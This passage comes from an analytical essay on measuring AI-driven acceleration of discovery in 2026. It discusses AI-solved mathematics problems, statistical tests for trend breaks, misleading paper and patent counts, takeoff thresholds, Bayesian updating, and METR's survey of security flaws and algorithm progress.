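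Later data do not support the idea that AI is merely good at searching for exceptions, which people wondered about because the unit distance and Jacobian results were both counterexamples. That would have made the wave less impressive, since a counterexample can be easier to find by brute persistence than a general proof. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share for AI in the October release, 78 of 372.

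The October release also makes it possible to calculate a failure rate, which is rare. OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9 percent. It claimed full solutions for only 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent, so the rate for full solutions is closer to 6 percent. Of the 372 results, 42 percent came with complete Lean proofs. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Even if a fifth of the results without a complete Lean proof turned out to be wrong, about 330 results would remain.

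With a success rate of 9 percent, the model failed on more than nine problems in ten. A human mathematician would also fail on nearly all of the 4,000, and could not attempt them all in a lifetime. Much of the model's advantage is that each failed attempt takes little time and money.

### Why steady improvement can look like an explosion

The number of solved problems can jump without a jump in AI's ability. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve with an average of 100 points and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that AI can solve every problem below its level, and that its level rises by 10 points every six months.

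| AI's level | Problems within reach | Newly solved in the half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | |
| 80 | 91 | 86 |
| 90 | 635 | 544 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,365 |
| 110 | 3,365 | 1,365 |
| 120 | 3,909 | 544 |
| 130 | 3,995 | 86 |

The number of new solutions rises more than sixfold between the second row and the third, even though AI improves no faster than before. It later falls just as steeply, although AI gets no worse. Real problems are messier, since AI finds some hard ones easy and some easy ones hard. But the example shows why we can't infer the speed of AI progress from the number of theorems it proves. The mathematical results of 2026 could have come from models that were improving steadily and happened to pass the difficulty level of many open problems.

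The falling half of the table leads to the most common objection, that mathematicians had built up a backlog over generations and AI can clear it only once. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are a limited resource, which used to be replaced slowly as people who struggled with one problem found new ones along the way. If AI removes the struggle, fewer new problems may appear.

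The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* reports that some researchers have already stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers so that bots cannot collect them. If the habit spreads, fewer open problems will be published while demand for them rises sharply.

For the most famous problems, the objection must be right eventually. At least four of djbinder's hundred were solved before 2026 and AI has since solved 32, so at most 64 remain, and a pace of 64 a year would exhaust them within a year. The number of new solutions would fall sooner if AI kept solving the same share of what was left. The 32 were about a third of the problems then open, and at that rate AI would solve about 21, 14 and 9 in the next three half-years, which would look like a decline in its ability to anyone who watched only the count.

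Less famous problems are far more numerous. The website Left to Solve, which invites the public to set AI agents on open problems, lists 57,410. It opened on November 26, and by the following Monday it reported 2,616 solutions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many were minor questions about sequences of whole numbers, and some agents had proved a wrongly stated version of the problem. At that pace, agents would finish the list in about three and a half months. It will surely take longer, since they will solve the easy problems first.

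The best reply to the objection is that solutions also create new problems to work on. The unit distance technique led to a second result within a week, and other researchers have already built on the October zeta paper. But these are follow-up results rather than new conjectures, and mathematics needs both. The blogger thezvi quotes the economist Joshua Gans's view that nobody can yet show AI is better than people at making conjectures.

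A good test is to look only at problems that people or AI systems pose from 2027 onwards. If many of them are deep and AI solves them within months, mathematics will be moving faster. If the new problems are few or shallow, AI will mostly have been clearing a backlog in 2026. Those proofs would still be a lasting gain, but AI would not keep producing them at the same pace.

### Proofs and understanding

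Many mathematicians object to the count itself. Tao's blog post *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) contains a letter of September 11 signed by him and 24 other Fields Medalists. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for insight. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook.

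The signatories fear that mass-produced answers will break this chain. Companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without people willing to develop them, and students would lose the problems they learn on. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares mass-producing answers to airdropping somebody on the summit of Everest.

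If the number of solved problems stops tracking mathematical understanding, a rise in that number is weak evidence that understanding has grown. A 16-fold rise in solved problems could come with a much smaller rise in what mathematicians understand, much as the number of new apps doubled while downloads hardly rose.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no single person can absorb. On this view, people can use a computer-checked proof at once and study it later. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the signatories about understanding but points out that universities have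 for decades rewarded researchers for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it.

Nguyen's reply is convincing about the use of results, but it doesn't show that understanding has sped up, and the Riemann proof suggests that understanding lags. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, told the BBC in early December that he thought nobody yet fully understood the proof, as Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports, though that was only two weeks after the announcement. People had already cut the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, and in one version to 76,000, according to Defector.

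AI may also help explain its results. Days after the Riemann proof, Claude solved Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 problem about the limits of computation, and wrote a 70-page article about it. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua found the article elegant and creative, and said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used. If AI systems can regularly write papers that specialists learn from, the gap between solving a problem and understanding the solution should narrow.

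Martin Hairer, who signed the letter and also advises OpenAI on its releases, offers a measure that both sides could accept. He told Hindustan Times (2026) that a problem's real importance lies in the new avenues it opens and in what its proof reveals about other problems. In a few years, researchers could check whether later work uses the methods of AI proofs from 2026 about as often as those of equally famous human proofs. If it does, counting solutions will have been a fair guide.

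### Whether money explains it

Another objection is that AI companies spent heavily on one small field. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for the companies' smartest models. OpenAI put millions of dollars' worth of computing into the Millennium problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Spending on this scale was new to pure mathematics, and enough money might produce a temporary burst of results in almost any field.

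That may well explain part of the Navier-Stokes result, but it fits the October release less well. Leech and colleagues put the computing for a typical result very roughly at $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. OpenAI made nearly 11 attempts for each success. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each success took about 32 hours of computing and cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The whole set of 4,000 attempts would then have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which a university could pay.

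These figures leave out the far larger cost of creating the model. But companies can spread that cost over everything else the model does, and Left to Solve shows that members of the public can already get new, if mostly minor, results with ordinary subscriptions. The objection is stronger when applied to training, because companies have concentrated on problems whose answers a computer can check.

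This affects what to expect if companies put the same effort into other fields. After seeing the October results, the economist Kevin Bryan wrote that an AI company's first priority should be to do the same for medicine, cancer and batteries, as thezvi reports. If those fields have lacked only money and attention, they should advance sharply soon after companies turn to them.

Mathematics also needs no experiments, unlike most other sciences, so it never faced the kind of delays that hold back drug research. Even in physics, the science closest to mathematics, physicists must eventually determine which of several consistent theories is true. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

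Shashua replies that mathematics has enormous practical consequences because all science rests on it. This is true of mathematics as a whole, but science relies mostly on long-established parts. Leech and colleagues see no practical value in the October zeta result. It removes randomness from some algorithms, but the randomized versions are already fast. New theorems may matter greatly to physics or engineering one day, but they seem unlikely to speed up either within a few years.

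### Spreading to other fields, and feeding on itself

In May 2026, AI had just settled its first fairly famous open problem in mathematics. By the end of November, it had helped to settle about a third of the most famous ones. A whole field can therefore advance sharply within months, and mathematics is a counterexample to the claim, made before 2026, that institutions and habits always make such changes take decades. It is less clear whether the acceleration will spread to other fields or reinforce itself.

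Forecasts differ sharply on how far AI's skill in mathematics will spread to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called mathematics the canary in the coal mine and told the BBC that scientific breakthroughs could come decades earlier than researchers had expected. *Understanding AI*, however, raises the possibility that the skill hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

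Theoretical computer science has also had a run of major results, but it is too similar to mathematics for them to distinguish between these views. Fields where tests are quick but physical, such as chemistry that a robot can carry out overnight, would be more informative. Smith describes an early case in which an OpenAI model, connected to an automated laboratory, tested 6,000 combinations in each round and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. One such success is weak evidence about a whole field. A count like djbinder's for chemistry or molecular biology, with the list of questions fixed in advance, would be much stronger. If the rate of solutions there also rose several times over, the jump would clearly have spread beyond mathematics.

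Feedback is harder to see, and it could take two forms. Within mathematics, each new theorem might make others easier to prove, and this has already happened on a small scale. One of the October papers settles whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result.

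OpenAI could measure this effect by running the October model again on the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve, once with the 722 manuscripts available and once without them, using the same amount of computing each time. The model would solve some problems by luck in both runs. If it solved clearly more with the manuscripts, the difference would show how strongly new theorems lead to further theorems. Repeating the comparison after each round would show whether the effect was growing or shrinking.

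The other form of feedback would run through AI research. Altman was referring to this in 2025 when he called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of self-improvement. Better mathematics might lead to better training methods, which would produce models that are better at both mathematics and AI research. The wave of 2026 does not show this feedback, because the models could have improved through human research and more chips alone. To show it, a company would have to trace better training methods to its models' own ideas and find that each generation of models contributed more to the next with the same computing power.

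## How large a change would count as evidence

The jump in mathematics in 2026 was large enough to see without statistics. In most other fields, the first changes will probably be smaller and the data noisier. Anyone checking whether chemistry or the economy has sped up therefore has to decide how big a change would be convincing, preferably before seeing the figures.

### Turning "faster" into a test

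A trend break is a change in a series' slope that is too large for its earlier trend and noise to explain. To test for one fairly, a researcher should write down in advance which series to watch, how fast it was growing, how widely it usually scatters around its trend, and how large a change AI ought to cause by what date. Out of thousands of possible series, some will always have just had a record year, and anyone who chooses afterwards can pick one of those. Leaving the date open creates the same problem, because every extra year is another chance to find a lucky result.

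Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends agreeing in advance on a "trigger point", such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may look too modest to cause alarm. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* sets fixed cut-offs for economic series at the 80th and 95th percentiles of simulations based on older trends.

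Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, give a full example of such a test. They analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines, and fitted each yearly series with two straight lines that meet in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out:

y = a + b₁ × (year − 2015) + b₂ × max(0, year − 2022)

The last term is zero until 2022, so b₁ is the old slope and b₂ is the change in slope afterwards. The test calculates the probability that noise alone would produce a b₂ at least as large as the one observed. Because each test was run on five disciplines, the usual 5 percent limit was divided by five, and a break was accepted only if this probability was below 1 percent.

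The clearest breaks were in the number of computer science papers. North America's yearly total had been growing by about 1,200 papers a year, and after 2022 it grew by about 3,500 a year. Noise would produce a change that large about once in 20,000 tries. Most older trends in how scientists write and collaborate continued.

Their results also show how such tests can mislead. They tested paper numbers for five regions in each of five disciplines, and eight of the 25 tests were significant at the 1 percent level, which is 5 percent divided by five. If they had divided by 25 to account for all the tests, only four would have been significant, three in computer science and one in physics.

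A statistically significant break can also have a mundane cause. Life science papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, a change that noise would produce about once in 2,000 tries. Much of the similarity came from standard passages about licences and authors' roles. When Bekkerman and colleagues compared only technical terms and removed 105 stock phrases, the break was no longer significant.

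It would also be a mistake to read "no significant break" as "no change". The variety of words in physics papers grew more than four times as fast after 2022 as before, but the change narrowly failed the significance test because there were only three yearly data points after the break. The study's title is also broader than its evidence. The study measured how many papers scientists write and what the papers look like, which reveals little about how fast they make discoveries. Its data also end before the wave of 2026.

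### Counting solved problems

Solved problems are closer to discoveries than papers are, but most lists of open problems are short, so luck strongly affects how many are solved in a given year. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* examined several such lists in August 2026. One, a list of 100 problems kept by the mathematician Ben Green, had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year.

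Suppose the rate is exactly two a year and each solution arrives independently. The number of solutions in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of k solutions is e^(−2) × 2^k / k!. The middle column below adds up these chances, and the last column shows what they would be if AI had tripled the rate to six a year.

| Solutions in one year | Chance at the old rate of two | Chance if the rate has tripled |
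|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 94% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 85% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 71% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 55% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 39% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 26% |

Six solutions in a year would be good evidence that the rate had risen. Fewer than six would be weak evidence that it had not, because even a tripled rate would produce fewer than six in 45 percent of years.

The evidence is much weaker if someone was watching many lists. With 20 lists, the chance that at least one reaches six solutions by luck is 28 percent. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5 percent, the risk for each list has to be below 0.25 percent, which means requiring eight solutions instead of six. If the rate tripled, any given list would reach eight only about a quarter of the time.

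Adding the lists together works better. Twenty lists should yield 40 solutions a year at the old rate, and luck alone would produce 60 or more only about 0.2 percent of the time. A 50 percent rise is therefore easy to see in the total, although three solutions instead of two on a single list could easily be luck. The researcher still has to choose the 20 lists in advance.

These calculations assume that solutions arrive independently, but often they don't, because one new method may solve several problems. Suppose there is one breakthrough a year on average and each solves two problems. The average is still two solutions a year, but a year with at least six solutions now requires only three breakthroughs, so its probability rises from 1.7 percent to 8 percent. AI probably makes such clusters more common, since a company can run one model on thousands of problems and publish all the results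 on the same day.

By August 2026, METR had found three more solutions to problems on Green's list, one of which settled only half a problem. At a rate of two a year, the expected number in eight months is about 1.3, and the chance of three or more is about 15 percent. Green's list alone was therefore no evidence of a break at that point.

By contrast, the 32 solutions in half a year in djbinder's ranking would be very unlikely at the old rate. Even if the record year of four solutions had been typical, we would expect only two in half a year, and the chance of 32 would be far below one in a billion billion. If solutions came in clusters, with every breakthrough solving eight of the problems at once, the chance of the four or more breakthroughs needed to reach 32 would still be only about one in 7,500.

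Dates can also be unreliable. METR had to infer when each Erdős problem was solved from the year of the paper cited in the online list, which the list's maintainer warns against. The resulting series rises in 2024, before AI was producing notable proofs, and METR has no good explanation for this. That unexplained rise makes it harder to attribute a later one to AI.

### Noisy growth rates

For a growth rate, the main question is how long one has to wait. Suppose the average rises by δ percentage points and individual years scatter around it with a standard deviation of σ points. The number of years needed to confirm the rise is roughly

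n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ / δ)².

The 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. If productivity growth averages 1 percent with a σ of 1.5 points, confirming a rise to 2 percent takes about 14 years. A rise to 10 percent would be detectable in the first year. The time required is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so a change three times as large takes a ninth as long to confirm.

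The 1.5 points are only an illustration. Williams (2026), who runs the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, says in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* that yearly US productivity growth has swung between −2 and 7 percent around an average of just over 2 percent. If the swings follow a bell curve, nearly 80 years of data should span about five standard deviations, so σ would be roughly 1.8 points.

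| Rise in average growth | Years to confirm, σ = 1.5 | Years to confirm, σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14 | 20 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 5 |
| 3 points | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 9 points | less than 1 | less than 1 |

If AI had raised American productivity growth by a full percentage point in 2025, a large gain by historical standards, this method would not confirm it until the mid-2040s. The lack of a confirmed rise today is therefore almost no evidence against an effect of that size. It is strong evidence against a rise to 10 percent, which would soon be obvious. Even if growth did reach 10 percent, it would be wise to wait for a second year of data, since output can also jump when an economy recovers from a recession.

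An earlier change in American productivity growth fits these long waits. Growth slowed in the early 1970s, but the president's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend only gradually for most of the decade, then cut it sharply in 1979. Williams doesn't blame the forecasters, because a standard statistical filter would have been about as slow. Such a filter moves its estimate of the trend by a fraction of the gap between actual growth and that estimate. If that fraction were a tenth a year, for example, the filter would need nearly seven years to register half of a lasting change.

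Better methods can detect a change in trend sooner. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) assumes that the economy switches between a slow trend of 1.3 percent and a fast one of 3.0 percent, and estimates the probability of each. By the formula above, it would take about seven years to tell these trends apart. The model detected the shifts of 1997 and 2005 within about two years, partly because it also uses wages and consumption, which follow the same long-run trend as productivity.

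Because the model responds quickly, it has given several false alarms, mostly around recessions. It is also sensitive to revisions. In August 2024 it still indicated slow growth. By November, after official statisticians had revised figures going back to 2018 and added a new quarter, its estimated probability of fast growth was 41 percent. The revision raised annual productivity growth by only about 0.2 percentage points, though it raised wages and consumption by more.

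### Why counts of papers and patents mislead

A change in a count can be statistically significant even if the count measures the wrong thing. The number of papers, for example, depends on how many researchers there are, what their employers reward and how long a paper takes to write. AI has sharply reduced that writing time.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They used the wording of abstracts to identify authors who had started writing with a language model, then compared them with similar authors who had not. Adopters posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, 53 percent more in biology and 60 percent more in the social sciences. The gains were largest for researchers with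 Asian names at Asian institutions, up to 89 percent, which suggests that much of the benefit came from easier writing in English.

Some of the increase may not be due to AI. The method dates adoption from the first paper that appears machine-assisted, and researchers are more likely to produce such a paper when they are already publishing a lot. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. But even if AI only helped researchers write papers faster, it could noticeably raise the total number of papers. If 40 percent of researchers each posted 50 percent more papers, the total would rise by 20 percent, even with no additional discoveries.

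Quality may fall at the same time. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to pass peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted, so polished writing no longer helps editors find good work. Suppose the number of papers doubles from 100 to 200 while the share worth reading falls from 20 to 12 percent. The number worth reading then rises by only a fifth, from 20 to 24, and readers have to search through twice as many papers.

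The problem has grown since. METR reports that arXiv received 377 papers in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) in January 2026 and 743 in July. AI had begun to prove theorems by then, so part of the increase probably reflects real discoveries, but METR is right not to use the number of papers to measure them.

Patent counts have similar faults. Companies file patents to block rivals or bargain in lawsuits as well as to protect inventions, and filing subsidies can raise the count without any change in research. Language models also make applications cheaper to draft. A rise in patents would be more convincing evidence if the share that companies license, build into products or pay to renew held steady.

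The best-known cautionary example of such figures comes from a paper on materials discovery. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment in which a large company gave an AI tool to more than a thousand scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. The paper followed AI's effect from the laboratory to the product, which seemed to be the evidence that earlier studies lacked, and leading economists praised it.

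In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. No significance test would have caught the problem, because such tests don't check whether the data are reliable. The figures should not count as evidence for or against a large effect, since discrediting a study that reported one doesn't show that the effect is small.

### Published thresholds for a takeoff

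Several researchers have said how fast progress would have to become to count as a takeoff. AI Impacts records a test based on world output, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In his "slow takeoff", output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and within eight years before it first doubles within two.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as output growing more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. Forethought's threshold is a century of technological progress in a decade. Converting that to output growth requires an assumption about how much technology contributes. If technology normally raises output per person by 2 percent a year, a century of progress multiplies output per person about sevenfold, and achieving that in ten years requires growth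 of 22 percent a year.

| Threshold | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World output today | 3% | 23 years |
| Christiano's eight-year doubling | 9% | 8 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Forethought's century in a decade, if all of it reached output | 22% | 3.5 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's two-year doubling | 41% | 2 years |
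| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

Expressed as annual growth rates, the thresholds are closer together than they sound. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would involve growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times today's rate. Growth of 19 or 30 percent would be easy to recognise in economic data.

However, they would make poor alarms. Christiano's test, for instance, distinguishes a gradual takeoff from a sudden one, but only late. Under hyperbolic growth with e = 1, an eight-year doubling is followed by doublings of four years, two years and one. Someone who waited for the four-year doubling to finish would have only two years before the one-year doubling began. In a sudden takeoff, there might be no four-year doubling.

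Much smaller changes should also shift opinions. In a survey that Davidson cites, every economist thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. Several years of 6 percent global growth would therefore be startling, although it would meet none of the thresholds in the table.

The threshold of a century's progress in a decade is also hard to apply because progress has no natural unit. Forethought expects mathematics and computing to speed up much more than drug development, and argues that the average matters. If five of ten equally important fields kept their current pace, the other five would have to move 19 times as fast for the average to reach ten times. Someone who gave more weight to medicine could conclude that the same world was still far from the threshold.

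Forethought also calculates that such a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. Allowing for slow experiments, Forethought raises the figure to 10,000-fold. Even an extraordinary tenfold rise in research effort over a decade would therefore fall far short of either figure.

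### How far one observation should change a belief

An observation is evidence for one view over another only if the two views give it different chances. Bayes' rule states this exactly:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation on the first view / chance on the second).

Slow trials (the first view) or AI that is still mediocre at biology (the second view) could explain why there hasn't been a flood of new medicines. Suppose someone considers the two explanations equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

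If few new AI-designed drugs reach patients by the end of 2027, the odds between the two views should not change. Trials take years, so that outcome has perhaps a 95 percent chance under either view, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

A laboratory contest between AI and experienced scientists at choosing drug targets would help distinguish the two views. A clear AI win might have a 60 percent chance if the first view is right and a 15 percent chance if the second is. For someone who began by thinking the views equally likely, a clear AI win would raise the probability of the first view from 50 to 80 percent, and any other result would lower it to 32 percent.

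The possible rise and fall in confidence have to balance out on average. Before the contest, the chance of an AI win is 37.5 percent, the average of 60 and 15. A 37.5 percent chance of ending at 80 and a 62.5 percent chance of ending at 32 average out to 50, the starting point. A test can't support a view whichever way it comes out, so if a win would count in favour of the bottleneck view, the lack of one has to count against it.

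The percentages in such an example are guesses, and people who hold either view may dispute them. Writing them down before the result arrives is still useful, because afterwards almost everyone believes their own view predicted it.

The chance that a study is wrong limits how much it should change anyone's mind. Suppose a striking result has an 80 percent chance if AI has sped up research and a 1 percent chance if it has not. If the data are sound, the result multiplies the odds that AI has sped up research by 80. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the data are false or badly flawed and would show a striking effect either way, the multiplier falls to about 14. A much larger sample could not raise it above 20, because the 5 percent would remain. A second team that found the same effect in separate data would raise it to about 185.

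## What the public record shows for security flaws and algorithms

On August 14, 2026, Cunningham and Rush published METR's survey of discoveries, the most direct attempt so far to find trend breaks in several fields at once. They concluded that reports of security flaws had risen sharply, mathematics had sped up somewhat, and algorithms showed no clear change.

The paper counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a more efficient version of an existing algorithm. This allows a theorem to be compared with a faster chess program, but it leaves out advances that companies keep secret. The paper uses January 2026 as the date from which AI's effects might become visible, and mainly looks at each field's total output, whether or not anyone credited AI. That is sensible, because credits are patchy. Microsoft says AI is behind its recent surge in security fixes, yet only 26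 of its first 1,927 flaws of 2026 had any mention of AI.

The survey is not a formal test, and Cunningham and Rush call their observations very loose. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and although Cunningham and Rush checked the results, they expect some mistakes remain.

Mathematics was the middle case, with a verdict of "somewhat". Monthly combinatorics papers had roughly doubled since January, but lists of open problems gave weaker evidence. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, had 17 solutions, 13 of them from 2010 or earlier, and none credited to AI. The verdict was soon out of date. By December, AI had helped to solve about a third of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

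### Flaws in software

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to take over a computer. Most public flaws receive a number in a standard catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The last column below shows METR's counts for part of 2026 as a yearly rate.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
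| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

The American national database of security flaws, which covers all software, had added as many entries by early August as in all of 2025, about 1.7 times the 2025 rate.

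AI has also greatly increased the amount of new code, and new code contains new flaws. That could explain part of the rise in the national database, but it hardly explains an eightfold rise in cURL, a mature program that has not grown nearly that much. People and AI systems probably found mistakes in cURL that everyone had overlooked for years. AI is credited with finding 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL.

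Many of the new flaws are minor, but the number of serious ones has also risen. In cURL, flaws rated above "low" rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 counted 8,539 flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026). Kaspersky, another security company, found that the number of critical flaws rose 2.5-fold in the third quarter and the total number of flaws rose 2.9-fold, according to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026).

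The number of flaws Microsoft fixes has risen much further since the survey. IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026) lists the monthly counts. Microsoft fixed 556 flaws from January to May, only 15 percent more than in the same months of 2025, but 4,869 from June to November, nearly eight times as many as a year earlier. (The article's total for the year is about 5 percent lower than the sum of its months, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The sharp rise therefore began in the summer rather than in January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes the rise to Microsoft's use of AI to search its own products, which the company had warned customers about in July.

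Attackers use very few of these flaws. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the catalogue had gained about 95,000 entries in 2026 by November 10, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added only 217 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. VulnCheck, a company that keeps a broader list, found 10 percent more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of new catalogue entries grew by 45 percent.

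Google's figures are less reassuring. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month from January to August, up about 70 percent from 10.5 in 2025. Such counts are small enough that one busy group of attackers can shift them, and none of the lists is complete. Ryan Dewhurst, who runs a firm that tracks exploitation, points out in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026) that CISA's list is biased towards the needs of American federal agencies. Adding a flaw to the list gives those agencies a deadline for fixing it, so the choice to add it is partly a policy decision.

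A flaw that somebody finds and fixes before any attack is a success, but it never appears in the count of exploited flaws, which mainly measures how attackers are doing. So the gap between flaws found and flaws exploited, unlike the gap between new apps and downloads, is not a sign that the extra output has little value. The flaws found by AI also seem to be about as dangerous as the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to AI, or 1.3 percent, which is roughly the rate for all flaws.

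The public counts may understate the acceleration. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, but only 126 were in the catalogue when VulnCheck checked. Some of the others may be duplicates or too minor to list, and some may not have been fixed yet. Google's researchers add that large cloud companies often repair flaws in their own systems without requesting a catalogue number.

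### Seven measures of better algorithms

For algorithms, METR looked for series with a long history and a single number to follow.

| Series | What it measures | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a fixed standard | Regular gains since September 2025; AI credited with five, a small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | AI cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, not an unusual gain |
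| Hutter Prize | Compression of 1 GB of Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program on fixed hardware | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public library of optimisation problems | Largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 |
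| Matrix multiplication | How fast the work grows with the size of the matrices | Almost flat since 1990 |

Cunningham and Rush found the lack of an acceleration puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing power.

Most of these series could not have shown a break by August. Gurobi publishes one speed figure a year, and METR's last figure was for 2025, before the candidate break. The Hutter Prize had seen no record for almost three years, so another seven months without one meant little. Progress in the nanoGPT series did speed up after eight slow months, but that was in September 2025, also before the candidate break. Nobody knows how much of the speedup came from AI help that contributors did not mention.

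The chess program Stockfish provides the best evidence. Every development version plays 20,000 games against the same opponent, which is enough to measure its strength to within a few Elo points, the standard unit of chess strength. (A player who is 50 points stronger scores about 57 percent.) Stockfish would gain about 30 points between January and mid-August at its usual pace and about 60 at twice that pace, a difference that would be easy to see. METR saw no such change. The only contribution credited to a language model was a change in July that made the program 0.6 percent faster. This is good evidence that AI had not sped up every kind of algorithm by August, but it comes from only one program.

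### Why flaws rose and algorithms did not

METR offers four possible reasons for the difference, one of which is money. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free model use for finding and fixing flaws, and Microsoft's numbers jumped when it began searching its own code with AI. Nobody has announced a comparable programme for chess engines. But spending can't be the whole explanation, because people have used AI heavily on nanoGPT with little progress.

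To measure how much money matters, researchers could give the same model equal budgets for finding flaws in a large program and for speeding up an optimisation program, then compare each result with what human specialists achieve for the same amount. If AI beat the specialists by a similar margin in both tasks, unequal spending would explain most of the gap.

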